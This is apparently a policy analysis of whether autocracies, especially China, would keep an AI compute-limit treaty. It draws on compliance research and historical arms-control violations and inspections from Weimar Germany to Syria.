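A personalist regime is an autocracy in which the party, the army and other elites do not effectively constrain the leader. According to Weeks's figures, foreigners believe threats from party-run autocracies about as readily as threats from democracies, but believe threats from personalist rulers much less readily.

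A military threat is public, so the people who could punish a leader for backing down know when he has done so. A covert AI project that broke a compute limit would be secret, and the senior officials who knew about it would probably be taking part. They would have no reason to punish the leader for cheating, though they might punish him for getting caught. Audience costs would then raise L, the loss on discovery, without making discovery more likely. In the earlier example of a three-year project whose success was worth 10, doubling L from 2 to 4 would lower the yearly chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 45% to 34%. But these officials might also turn on a leader who kept the agreement while China fell behind.

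Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, studied treaties instead of threats, and looked at signing and compliance together. She found that only one type of autocracy differs clearly from democracies, a party regime dominated by one person, which she calls bossism. Bosses are more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to comply with them. Other autocracies differ from democracies slightly or not at all. Governments of every type, including democracies, also sign more readily with a boss and then comply less. If China is a boss regime, this would be a reason to expect worse compliance from the United States too.

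Weeks and Chyzh used different evidence and both found the weakness mainly where one person rules, which makes the result more convincing. But researchers can count only the violations that somebody discovered. Autocracies probably commit more violations that go undetected, so similar recorded rates of compliance could hide a real difference. The problem is worst for secret military projects.

### Who signs, and why that misleads

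Some autocrats sign treaties they have no intention of keeping. *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff 2012) used data from 113 countries and found that autocrats who went on to ratify the Genocide Convention or the UN Convention Against Torture had tortured more beforehand than those who did not. In Chad, Idriss Déby responded to repeated coup attempts with large-scale torture before he signed the torture convention in 1995.

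Joining had at best a small effect on how these governments treated people. Autocrats who joined also stayed in power longer than those who did not, though that doesn't prove the treaties helped them. Hollyer and Rosendorff look for the explanation in autocrats' struggles with their opponents at home. James Vreeland, whose work they discuss, thinks opposition parties can lead a dictator both to torture and to sign, because a dictator who tolerates some opposition has more activists to torture and faces pressure from those parties to sign.

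States rarely punish each other for breaking human rights treaties. A compute limit would be different because the United States would see itself as the victim of Chinese cheating and want to respond. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai points out that the expectation of punishment helped secure compliance with some US–Soviet arms agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions. Autocracies' compliance with human rights treaties is therefore a better guide to how they would treat a vague AI safety pledge than to how they would treat a limit that a rival was watching closely.

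These treaties attracted some of the worst offenders, whereas an arms control treaty with strict inspections may attract mostly governments that never wanted the weapon. In both cases, selection (which states join and which stay out) distorts the compliance rate. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a related point about easy treaties, but selection can also distort the rate for demanding ones.

A high compliance rate among autocracies that signed a treaty doesn't show that other autocracies would comply if they joined. Suppose that 30 of 100 autocracies would keep an inspection treaty and 70 would cheat. If 27 of the first group and three of the second sign, 90% of the signatories comply, but 67 of the 70 states that didn't sign would cheat if persuaded to join.

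China might stay out of an agreement to limit compute, because it would have to give up compute that it is spending heavily to get. The United States might have to offer it a lot in return for signing. Researchers can partly correct for the fact that states choose which agreements to join by comparing signatories with similar states that stayed out. But they can match states only on things they can measure, such as income or trade, and not on whether a government intends to cheat.

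### What governments and officials say they want

Researchers can observe support for agreements more easily than compliance. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, call the link between regime type and international cooperation one of the most consistent findings in the study of world politics. For example, democracies have been quicker to open their markets and to join human rights treaties. But trade may explain part of the link. *What Drives International Cooperation?* (2025), a study of World Trade Organization negotiations, finds that democracies are more cooperative only where trade ties are close, and that they then cooperate with autocracies too.

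Tobias Risse analysed UN General Assembly votes on arms control from 1994 to 2016, along with the content and sponsors of 1,178 resolutions. According to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, he found that more democratic states gave more support to limits on conventional weapons. He found no such overall link for nuclear weapons, but democracies gave more support to proposals from other democracies than to those from autocracies. If governments come to see AI as they see nuclear weapons, some democracies might resist a compute limit partly because China helped write it.

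The voting record also suggests that rivalry need not turn a major power against arms control. *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control*, which uses the same kind of data, finds that rivalry with another major power gives a major power more to lose and more to gain from limits, so its support hardly changes. Smaller states are warier of arms control because the major powers can shape negotiations to spare their own weapons.

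Autocracies are not the only governments that oppose AI rules. In November 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing two UN resolutions on the military use of AI, which other states approved by large majorities (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). However, UN votes are almost no evidence of what a state would do in secret, because they are public and commit governments to very little.

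The most direct test would be to ask the officials who carry out treaties. *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, by Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, describes a survey experiment designed for 2,000 senior officials in ten democracies and autocracies. Each official would judge invented treaties that differed in subject, values, enforcement and how well other states complied. The researchers expected officials in democracies to favour compliance more than those in autocracies, especially with agreements on social and political reform. They expected a smaller difference on technical agreements that respect national autonomy and that most other autocracies keep.

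The experiment's results have not yet been published. In a January 2026 CV, Schmid (2026) lists the experiment as work in progress, with only an analysis plan available. The project's page, Stockholm University's *Forskningsprojekt Demokrati, autokrati och internationellt samarbete (DEMCOOP)*, does not list it among the publications.

It is hard to say which of the researchers' expectations would apply to a compute limit, because the limit would be highly technical but would also bring foreign inspectors into the country. Either way, the answers would come from ordinary ministries and agencies, whose staff might never hear of a covert project.

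### Democracies that cheated or left

Germany was a parliamentary democracy in the 1920s, and it secretly broke the Treaty of Versailles for years. The treaty limited its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. The army trained pilots at Lipetsk and later tank crews near Kazan, both in the Soviet Union, and the navy had submarines designed through a front company in the Netherlands.

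German democracy did expose some of this. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported the army's dealings with Moscow, the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann described them in parliament, and the government fell the next day. Within weeks the same chancellor returned to office with the same defence minister. The Allied powers still withdrew their inspectors in January 1927, and the school at Lipetsk stayed open until 1933. In 1931 a German court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison because his magazine had revealed secret work on military aircraft.

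So press freedom and an elected parliament made discovery more likely but did not stop the violation. Most Germans hated the treaty, which the victors had imposed on them, and many thought the people who exposed the army were traitors. China and the United States would have signed a compute limit by choice, which should make it easier to defend at home. But if people came to see it as a humiliation, a whistleblower in either country might get little sympathy. Weimar Germany is also an imperfect example of a democracy, because its army escaped much of the control that ministers were supposed to have over it.

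The United States more often leaves agreements openly. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating the last of these. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. It has also left the Paris climate agreement twice under President Trump, having rejoined under President Biden in between.

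Treaties usually allow withdrawal, so most of these decisions would not count as violations in a study of compliance. But they would matter just as much as violations to a partner that had given something up in return. Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues note in *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* that several democracies have recently wavered in their support for international organisations, while authoritarian states have increased their commitments.

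The risk of an American withdrawal could also make China harder to deter from cheating. If the United States had a one-in-four chance of leaving a compute limit in each presidential term, or about 7% a year, both governments would have less future cooperation to lose by cheating. In the repeated game, deterring either of them would then take a 19% yearly chance of detection instead of 11%. China might therefore break an agreement that it would have kept with a more reliable democracy.

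American voters could add to the problem. Democracy Without Borders' *How the rise of autocracies is reshaping global governance* reports that citizens of democracies judge the same behaviour more harshly when the partner is an autocracy. If China and Britain each made an honest mistake and filed a declaration late, China's might bring calls to leave the agreement when Britain's would not. The same article says that support for cooperation rises sharply when leaders tie it to concrete security and economic interests, so a president who wanted to keep the agreement could try to defend it on those grounds.

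### Xi between the Party and himself

If personalist regimes are the unreliable ones, how likely China is to keep an agreement depends heavily on whether it has become one. Weeks used a classification by the political scientist Barbara Geddes. In a single-party regime, the party influences policy, controls most access to power and has working local organisations. In a personalist regime, the leader personally controls the security services, and people need his favour to reach high office.

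China still has a ruling party of the kind Geddes describes, but it has moved towards personal rule. In 2018 it abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. In 2022 Xi took a third term as Party leader and filled the Party's top committee with allies. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that commands the armed forces.

That expulsion may mean that Xi can now remove anyone, so nobody is left to hold him to a promise, or that he removed a general because he still had something to fear from the army. Outsiders can't be sure which, and that uncertainty itself makes his promises less credible, because audience costs reassure foreigners only if they can see that a leader is at risk.

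Weeks put mixtures of party and personal rule in the personalist group. Today's China would therefore probably belong to the group that met resistance 48% of the time, rather than the group that met it 27% of the time. But these are averages over many countries and decades, and most personalist rulers had far weaker states than China's, so the figures are a reason for caution about China but can't predict what Xi would do.

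Personal rule probably does more to make compliance unpredictable than to make it less likely. If Xi decided that a compute limit was in China's interest, few officials would dare to run a secret project against his wishes, but few would dare to object if he decided to cheat. Under a more collective leadership, more people would have to consent to a covert project, and one of them might think it too dangerous.

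Xi is 73 and has no obvious successor, so a compute limit meant to last for decades would have to outlast him. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) presents a model in which insecurity among the people whose support a leader needs can make policy more volatile in autocracies but not in democracies. A new Chinese leader might have to reward the army or the security services for their support, and could do so with a covert AI project. He might also be more like the insecure autocrat in the first table, who would be deterred only if the chance of detection were at least 59%.

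A new leader could also inherit a covert project. In the earlier example, a 45% yearly chance of detection was enough to deter a government from starting a three-year project. A successor who found that project with one year left would risk detection for only that year, so deterring him from finishing it would require an 83% chance of detection in that year. An agreement could reduce this danger by giving every new leader a few months to declare hidden chips without penalty. He could then blame his predecessor and keep the treaty, if the other side believed he had declared them all.

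## Great-power records: Japan, the Soviet Union and Russia

Many of the autocracies in studies of compliance are weak enough for a great power to punish, but China is not. Japan between the world wars, the Soviet Union and modern Russia were not weak enough either, and all three signed arms treaties that limited things they cared about. They complied with some of these treaties for years, secretly violated others and openly withdrew from others.

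### Japan's battleships and cruisers

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. The treaty also banned nearly all new battleships and strictly limited the rebuilding of old ones, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. In return, Japan avoided a shipbuilding race with the United States that it could not have won. Japan, the United States, Britain and France also signed a companion treaty promising to keep things as they were in the Pacific, according to EBSCO's summary.

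The treaty had no inspectors. Inspectors were hardly necessary for battleships, because each took years to build in one of a few large shipyards. Smaller ships were easier to misdescribe, and the treaty did not oblige anyone to report details of new ships other than battleships and aircraft carriers, as the British prime minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1924).

Japan started no new battleship while the treaty was in force. In 1930 it signed a second treaty in London, which capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records that this treaty also extended the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, Prime Minister Hamaguchi's cabinet wanted the treaty as part of its policy of conciliation abroad and low spending at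 home. Nationalists protested, and one of them shot Hamaguchi that November.

Japan cheated on the tonnage limits for its cruisers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, calls the Mogami class probably the worst violators. The navy declared these four ships at 8,500 tons each, but they weighed about 11,000. Because the London treaty capped total tonnage, understating each ship's weight left room for more ships. Foreigners could not easily check the figures, since a ship's treaty weight excluded the fuel it carried at sea. The navy also designed the ships so that it could replace their 6-inch guns with 8-inch ones, and did so after the limits expired.

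The hidden weight came to about 10,000 tons, or 3% of Japan's battleship allowance. Japan's withdrawal from the Washington treaty mattered far more. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934 and kept using the treaties' procedures in the meantime. The U.S. State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* lists correspondence with London and Tokyo in 1936 about old ships that the three navies were keeping. In 1937, after the limits ended, Japan began building the *Yamato*, the largest battleship in history.

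Japan signed the London treaty under a cabinet drawn from an elected party, but the armed forces dominated the government by the time it gave notice to leave. This change of regime explains the withdrawal better than it explains the cheating, because the navy started the first of the overweight cruisers in 1931, when party politicians were still in office.

Japanese officers had resented the three-to-five ratio from the start. A compute limit that froze existing chip stocks would be much more unequal. By the figures in *AI 2040*, it would leave China with about a tenth of America's compute. Japan's record suggests that China might comply with such an agreement while it was weak and announce its withdrawal when it felt stronger.

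### Germ weapons behind a civilian front

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) reports that Soviet leaders had decided between 1969 and 1971 to start a large new weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. They were therefore already planning to break the convention when they signed it. The official records are still secret, so Zilinskas relies mostly on scientists from Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that did much of the work.

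One reason was ambition. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov knew Soviet biology was far behind and reportedly said the Party would not pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. Some former colleagues thought he had no interest in weapons and wanted money and influence for his field. Chinese AI researchers who wanted more chips could likewise promise their generals military uses.

Another was distrust. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and reporters watched the army destroy its stocks. The Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet scientists that the Americans were continuing in secret. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known this was false but may not have passed that on. The American government could show visitors its former laboratories,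 but it could not prove that it had no secret ones.

The Soviet biological weapons programme became the largest in the world. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes attempts to combine bacteria with viruses, so that an antibiotic given to kill the bacteria would release the virus. Records published by the National Security Archive show that the United States accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention over a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and that Moscow replied angrily. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments had no inside account until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

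His defection gives a rough check on the earlier estimates of how often frightened people talk. Tens of thousands worked in the programme, though many did not know its purpose. If 1,000 people knew enough to expose it, one defection in the 16 years after the first decree of 1973 implies that each had about a one in 16,000 chance of defecting in a given year. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 informed staff would have a 3% chance of a leak each year. If 5,000 people knew enough, that chance would be below 1%. A single defection is weak evidence, but both figures are lower than the 5% assumed earlier for a police state.

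Exposure did not stop the programme either. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal Kremlin papers on the cover-up. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had said before, and the ministry gave way. The British and American ambassadors protested privately in May. Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov told the scientist who brought him the draft reply that "none of what is written here is true", according to a University of Maryland presentation (2019).

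Hoffman also found that officials lied to each other. The Politburo member in charge of military industry sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a very selective account of the programme. A foreign government may therefore be negotiating with people who don't know what their own side is doing. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, however, knew a good deal about the programme when he told his American counterpart in August 1990 that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

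American and British experts visited the laboratories in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first post-Soviet president, ordered an end to the programme and admitted in 1992 that it had violated the convention. Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have since again claimed that it was purely defensive. Zilinskas believes that parts of it continue, but outsiders can't check because the military institutes remain closed.

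### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could guide defensive missiles. In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia.

Soviet diplomats said the radar was for tracking objects in space. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) published Soviet documents along with a declassified CIA report from 1986. The report concluded that the radar was meant to close a gap in early warning, and that the builders had chosen the site because it was cheaper and near transport. The violation was therefore probably a way to save money rather than the start of a national missile defence. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official,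 wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty, according to the text released by the National Security Archive.

In 1987 Moscow halted construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar for a year, and its senior ministers recommended pressing Washington for something in exchange. The National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* sets out a Soviet counter-charge that the United States had put a large new radar into service at Thule in Greenland, outside its own territory. In August 1988 Karpov privately told an American negotiator that Moscow recognised that the Krasnoyarsk radar was in the wrong location, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Soviets offered to keep it for space research instead.

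Washington insisted on dismantling the radar and would not conclude a treaty on strategic weapons without it. Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature in October 1989 that the radar, which he said was as large as the Egyptian pyramids, was an open violation of the ABM Treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). He told critics at home that dismantling it would save that treaty, clear the way for the strategic weapons treaty and give Moscow the right to demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England (second Los Angeles Times report, 1989). He also claimed that the leadership had needed time to learn the truth, although he had signed a memorandum on the radar two years earlier.

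Satellites proved where the radar stood, but Moscow took another six years to admit the violation. In the meantime, the violation hurt Moscow by strengthening the American case for building missile defences, as The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted at the time.

### Thousands of missiles destroyed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, over two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each side kept a team at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

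Moscow had a strong reason to comply with the INF Treaty. If the treaty failed, new American missiles would stay in Europe, and some of them could reach Soviet territory in minutes. NATO had agreed in 1979 to deploy these missiles while negotiating limits on Soviet ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

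During 1989 and 1990 the same Soviet government was destroying missiles under foreign supervision, giving up a radar it had lied about, and hiding a germ weapons programme. Shevardnadze and Karpov were involved in both the admission about the radar and the lies about the laboratories, so the nature of the regime and the honesty of its officials do not easily explain why it gave up one and hid the other. The radar was visible from space and stood in the way of a treaty Gorbachev wanted, while the laboratories looked civilian and the Americans and British raised them only in private.

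Gorbachev's policy of openness may also have mattered, since earlier leaders had seen the same evidence about the radar and admitted nothing. China's conduct under one agreement would be weak evidence of how it would behave under a compute limit unless the temptation to cheat and the checks against it were similar.

### The missile that ended a treaty

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. Russia had probably begun secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*).

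The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to the United States, Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but by combining them Russia developed a long-range missile that it could fire from a truck. A developer who divided a forbidden training run into several permitted ones would be using the same trick.

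The American response was slow:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2008 | American officials notice suspicious activity |
| 2013 | Washington raises the matter with Moscow |
| 2014 | Washington makes the charge public |
| 2016 | Russia reportedly deploys the missile |
| 2017 | Washington announces economic measures and research on a missile of its own |
| 2019 | The United States leaves the treaty |

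Russia did not acknowledge the missile's existence until the United States published its name, and then said its range was under 480 kilometres. American officials had given Russia the coordinates of tests and the names of companies involved, according to the U.S. State Department (2018), but Coats complained that Russian officials kept asking for more to find out how the Americans knew. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's container to foreign attachés and said the missile was slightly longer than a legal one because it had a bigger warhead and a new guidance system. American officials did not attend, arguing that displaying the container would prove nothing about the missile's range.

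Moscow in turn accused the United States of deploying missile-defence launchers in Romania that could also fire banned cruise missiles. It proposed that each side show the other its equipment. Washington refused and demanded that Russia destroy its disputed missiles and launchers. It maintained that the American launchers in Europe could not fire cruise missiles. But in August 2019, weeks after the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a similar type of launcher, and Putin said that the violation was now impossible to dispute, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia, China Criticize U.S. Missile Test*. The test made Moscow's suspicion more plausible, but it did not show that the launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

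Russia seems to have cheated for a modest gain. Jim Mattis, the American defence secretary at the time of the 2017 measures, had told senators that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage. Russia also had little to lose. The treaty bound the United States and the former Soviet states but left China free to build the same kind of missiles, and Putin had complained about this in 2007. As in the repeated game, a government that values a race almost as much as the agreement is much harder to deter. Coats believed that Russia wanted to break the treaty quietly while it continued to restrain the United States.

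### New START without inspectors

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged data and inspected each other's bases. The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Putin said that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat.

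The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) adds that American missile defences had upset the balance the treaty rested on, and that the United States had itself committed a material breach. The US government called the suspension legally invalid and took countermeasures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The Finnish Institute of International Affairs counts the suspension itself as a violation.

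Without Russian data, the U.S. State Department (2025) could no longer give totals for Russia's strategic weapons. Satellite images show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads a missile carries. Russia may have kept its promise, but outsiders had much less evidence to judge by than before.

In September 2025, as the treaty neared its end, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States observe its limits for another year. Washington gave no formal answer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that neither side was still bound, but the following week Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia says it will stick to limits of expired nuclear treaty*. Days later, an American official told an audience in Washington that he knew of no such understanding,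 RFE/RL reported.

Russia gave up little by making the offer, since it did not include a return to inspections. American officials also objected to the treaty itself because it left out short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States, as Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports. President Trump also wanted China in any successor. In November 2026 the leaders of all three countries promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

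An unrelated dispute could interrupt inspections of data centres in the same way. A promise to respect the cap in the meantime would offer less assurance than Russia's promise about missiles, because building hundreds of extra missiles takes years and requires factories, whereas China could in principle finish a forbidden training run on its existing chips within minutes.

### Where a compute limit fits

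The table compares the cases on four factors that could affect a government's choice. The entries are judgements, and seven well-known cases are too few to measure how much each factor matters.

| Case | Military value of cheating | Detection | Parity between the sides | Response to expect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's battleships | High | Easy | Three tons to five | American shipbuilding | Kept, then open withdrawal |
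| Japan's cruisers | Small | Hard, as nobody weighed them | Unequal totals | Weak | Secret excess |
| Soviet germ weapons | Unclear | Very hard | Equal ban, but Soviet biology behind | Weak | Secret violation |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Modest | Easy from space | Equal rules | No new strategic treaty | Violation, then dismantling |
| Soviet INF missiles | High | Easy with inspectors | Zero for both | American missiles in Europe | Kept |
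| Russia's 9M729 | Modest | Slow without inspectors | Equal, but China exempt | Weak for years | Secret violation |
| New START after 2023 | Modest | Hard without data | Equal ceilings | American build-up | Limits promised, checks refused |

These governments cheated even for modest military advantages when they expected a weak response. They kept limits on more important weapons when the other side could see a breach and respond in kind. Unequal terms contributed to Japan's open withdrawal, but the Soviet Union and Russia violated limits even when the terms were equal.

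A compute limit most resembles the ban on biological weapons. The equipment has ordinary civilian uses, a government could disguise a secret project as commercial or academic research, and each side would suspect the other of hiding one. Scientists hoping to advance their careers could also persuade leaders that the rival was already ahead.

A compute limit is only partly comparable to the Biological Weapons Convention. One reason is that the convention was unusually weak. It had no inspectors and no declared inventory, whereas the parties to a compute limit could count chips as they left a small number of factories. A large data centre is also much easier to find than a germ laboratory, so building one in secret would be more like building the Krasnoyarsk radar. The convention is a better guide to small clusters and the misuse of declared chips.

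The likely response to a violation differs too. The United States had voluntarily given up germ weapons and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it could raise its concerns about the Soviet programme quietly while it negotiated over Germany and missiles. It would probably be much less patient with a rival's secret AI project if it believed the project could bring lasting dominance. On the other hand, the governments in these cases cheated for small gains, so their record can't show how they would behave if they thought a single successful violation could bring such dominance.

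The United States refused to sign a strategic arms treaty while the Krasnoyarsk radar stood, and of all the responses to these violations, this came closest to working, because Gorbachev wanted the treaty. Negotiators could copy it by dividing a compute agreement into stages and withholding something Beijing wanted, such as a higher compute limit, until inspectors had settled their doubts about the previous stage. But the radar dispute lasted six years, so this method suits violations that stay harmless while diplomats argue.

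## Weaker dictatorships under inspection: Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran and Syria

Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran and Syria all secretly broke promises not to build nuclear or chemical weapons. Other states could threaten or punish them far more easily than they could China or Russia, and inspectors eventually entered all five. Their records are therefore a better guide to what would happen if a small dictatorship hid AI chips than if a great power did.

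The last column gives the approximate time between the start of the secret work, or the false declaration in Syria's case, and its discovery.

| State | Promise | Concealment | What exposed it | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | No nuclear weapons (NPT, 1969) | Secret plants with false civilian purposes | Inspectors and satellite images, 1991 | 9 |
| Libya | No nuclear weapons (NPT, 1975) | Purchases from smugglers | Western intelligence, 2003 | 6 |
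| North Korea | No nuclear weapons (NPT, 1985) | Understated plutonium | Laboratory samples, 1992 | 3 |
| Iran | No secret nuclear work (NPT, 1970) | Undeclared sites | An exiled opposition group, 2002 | 17 |
| Syria | No chemical weapons (2013) | An incomplete declaration | A new government's help, 2026 | 13 |

Five discoveries in 48 years of hiding work out to a discovery rate of about 10% a year, close to the 11% that was enough to deter cheating in the repeated game. The true rate is probably lower, because the table leaves out projects that nobody found.

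### What inspectors could find

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the NPT, visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. But they saw only the facilities Iraq had declared, which took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope needed for a bomb. The whole weapons programme cost more than $3 billion, according to Dillon and Baute's *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*. Its two main enrichment plants would together have produced enough uranium for about one bomb a year.

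After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to declare everything and open any site to inspectors. Iraq replied on 18 April 1991 that it had nothing to declare, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Inspectors arrived in May and found that the Iraqis had stripped the bombed buildings of equipment, but at Tarmiya they noticed that a supposed transformer factory had an enormous electricity supply.

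Just after the inspectors left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These turned out to be magnets for an enrichment method the United States had used in the Second World War. The inspectors returned and followed the magnets to a military camp, but the guards kept them out for three days while the equipment disappeared. At another camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment. On 7 July, 54 days after the first inspection began, Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme.

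Inspectors used satellite images to decide where to look, but people had to visit the sites to establish what the equipment was for. Even then, Iraq concealed important parts of the programme. Inspectors seized documents on bomb design that September, but Iraq did not reveal its main site for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, until August 1995. It also admitted then that it had started a crash programme to make a bomb from its reactor fuel. It made both disclosures only after Hussein Kamel, the minister in charge and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. Dillon and Baute describe the inspectors' rights of access as "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede".

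Inspectors in North Korea had much weaker powers but still found a discrepancy within months. In May 1992, North Korea told them that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. By July, samples from its laboratory contradicted this account, according to the IAEA. North Korea blamed a 1975 experiment and mistakes in the inspectors' calculations, according to United Nations (1995). The inspectors asked to visit two suspected waste stores, but North Korea refused, saying they were military buildings.

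North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal in June. In May 1994 it emptied its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing the fuel's history. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) concludes that the agency never obtained a complete picture of the programme. A few samples had shown that North Korea's declaration was false, but inspectors could not determine from them how much plutonium was missing.

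Syria gave up many weapons and hid others. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to ward off air strikes after a chemical attack near Damascus, according to AP (2026). The OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, reports in *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. All the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 were also destroyed. But inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration, which it had amended 20 times by October 2024, according to SNHR (2026), a Syrian human rights group.

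Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad that December, and the new government invited inspectors to sites he had not declared. In May 2026 they found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Syria had originally declared 26 sites, but the OPCW suspects more than 100 others. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, a pan-Arab newspaper, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August and found more suspicious equipment in November. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW still doubts that the country's declaration will ever be completely accurate.

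A government that surrendered most of its AI chips could likewise keep some back. The quantity it surrendered would show that it had responded to pressure, but not that it had declared all of its chips.

### Disarmed but unable to prove it

By 2003, Iraq had few banned weapons left to hide, but it could not prove this. In 1991 it had destroyed much of its chemical and biological stock without telling inspectors, and it later struggled to account for what it had destroyed. Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons after the invasion, concluded that Saddam had chosen not to keep militarily significant stocks between 1991 and 2003, according to PBS (2004).

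Duelfer thought Saddam had kept the outside world guessing about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction mainly to deter Iran. According to Arms Control Today, Saddam believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq from defeat by Iran in the 1980s, and that chemical and biological weapons had deterred the United States from overthrowing him after the Gulf War. Full cooperation with inspectors would have shown Iran that he no longer had them. RFE/RL reported that many senior Iraqi officers didn't know until late 2002 whether their country had such weapons.

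Braut-Hegghammer (2020) offers another explanation in *Cheater's Dilemma*. Iraq could not get sanctions lifted if it kept denying its past programmes, but revealing more also made relief unlikely because each admission exposed an earlier lie. In 2002 and 2003, new admissions would also have strengthened the case for war. The regime also had trouble making its own officials cooperate with inspectors, so foreigners could mistake a subordinate's obstruction for Saddam's order.

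Both explanations could be true. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of Duelfer's report, Saddam's motives are hard to establish because he dominated strategic decisions and discouraged dissent. Duelfer believed Saddam probably meant to revive the programmes once sanctions ended, but found no written plan to do so. Braut-Hegghammer's account draws on new primary sources about debates inside the government.

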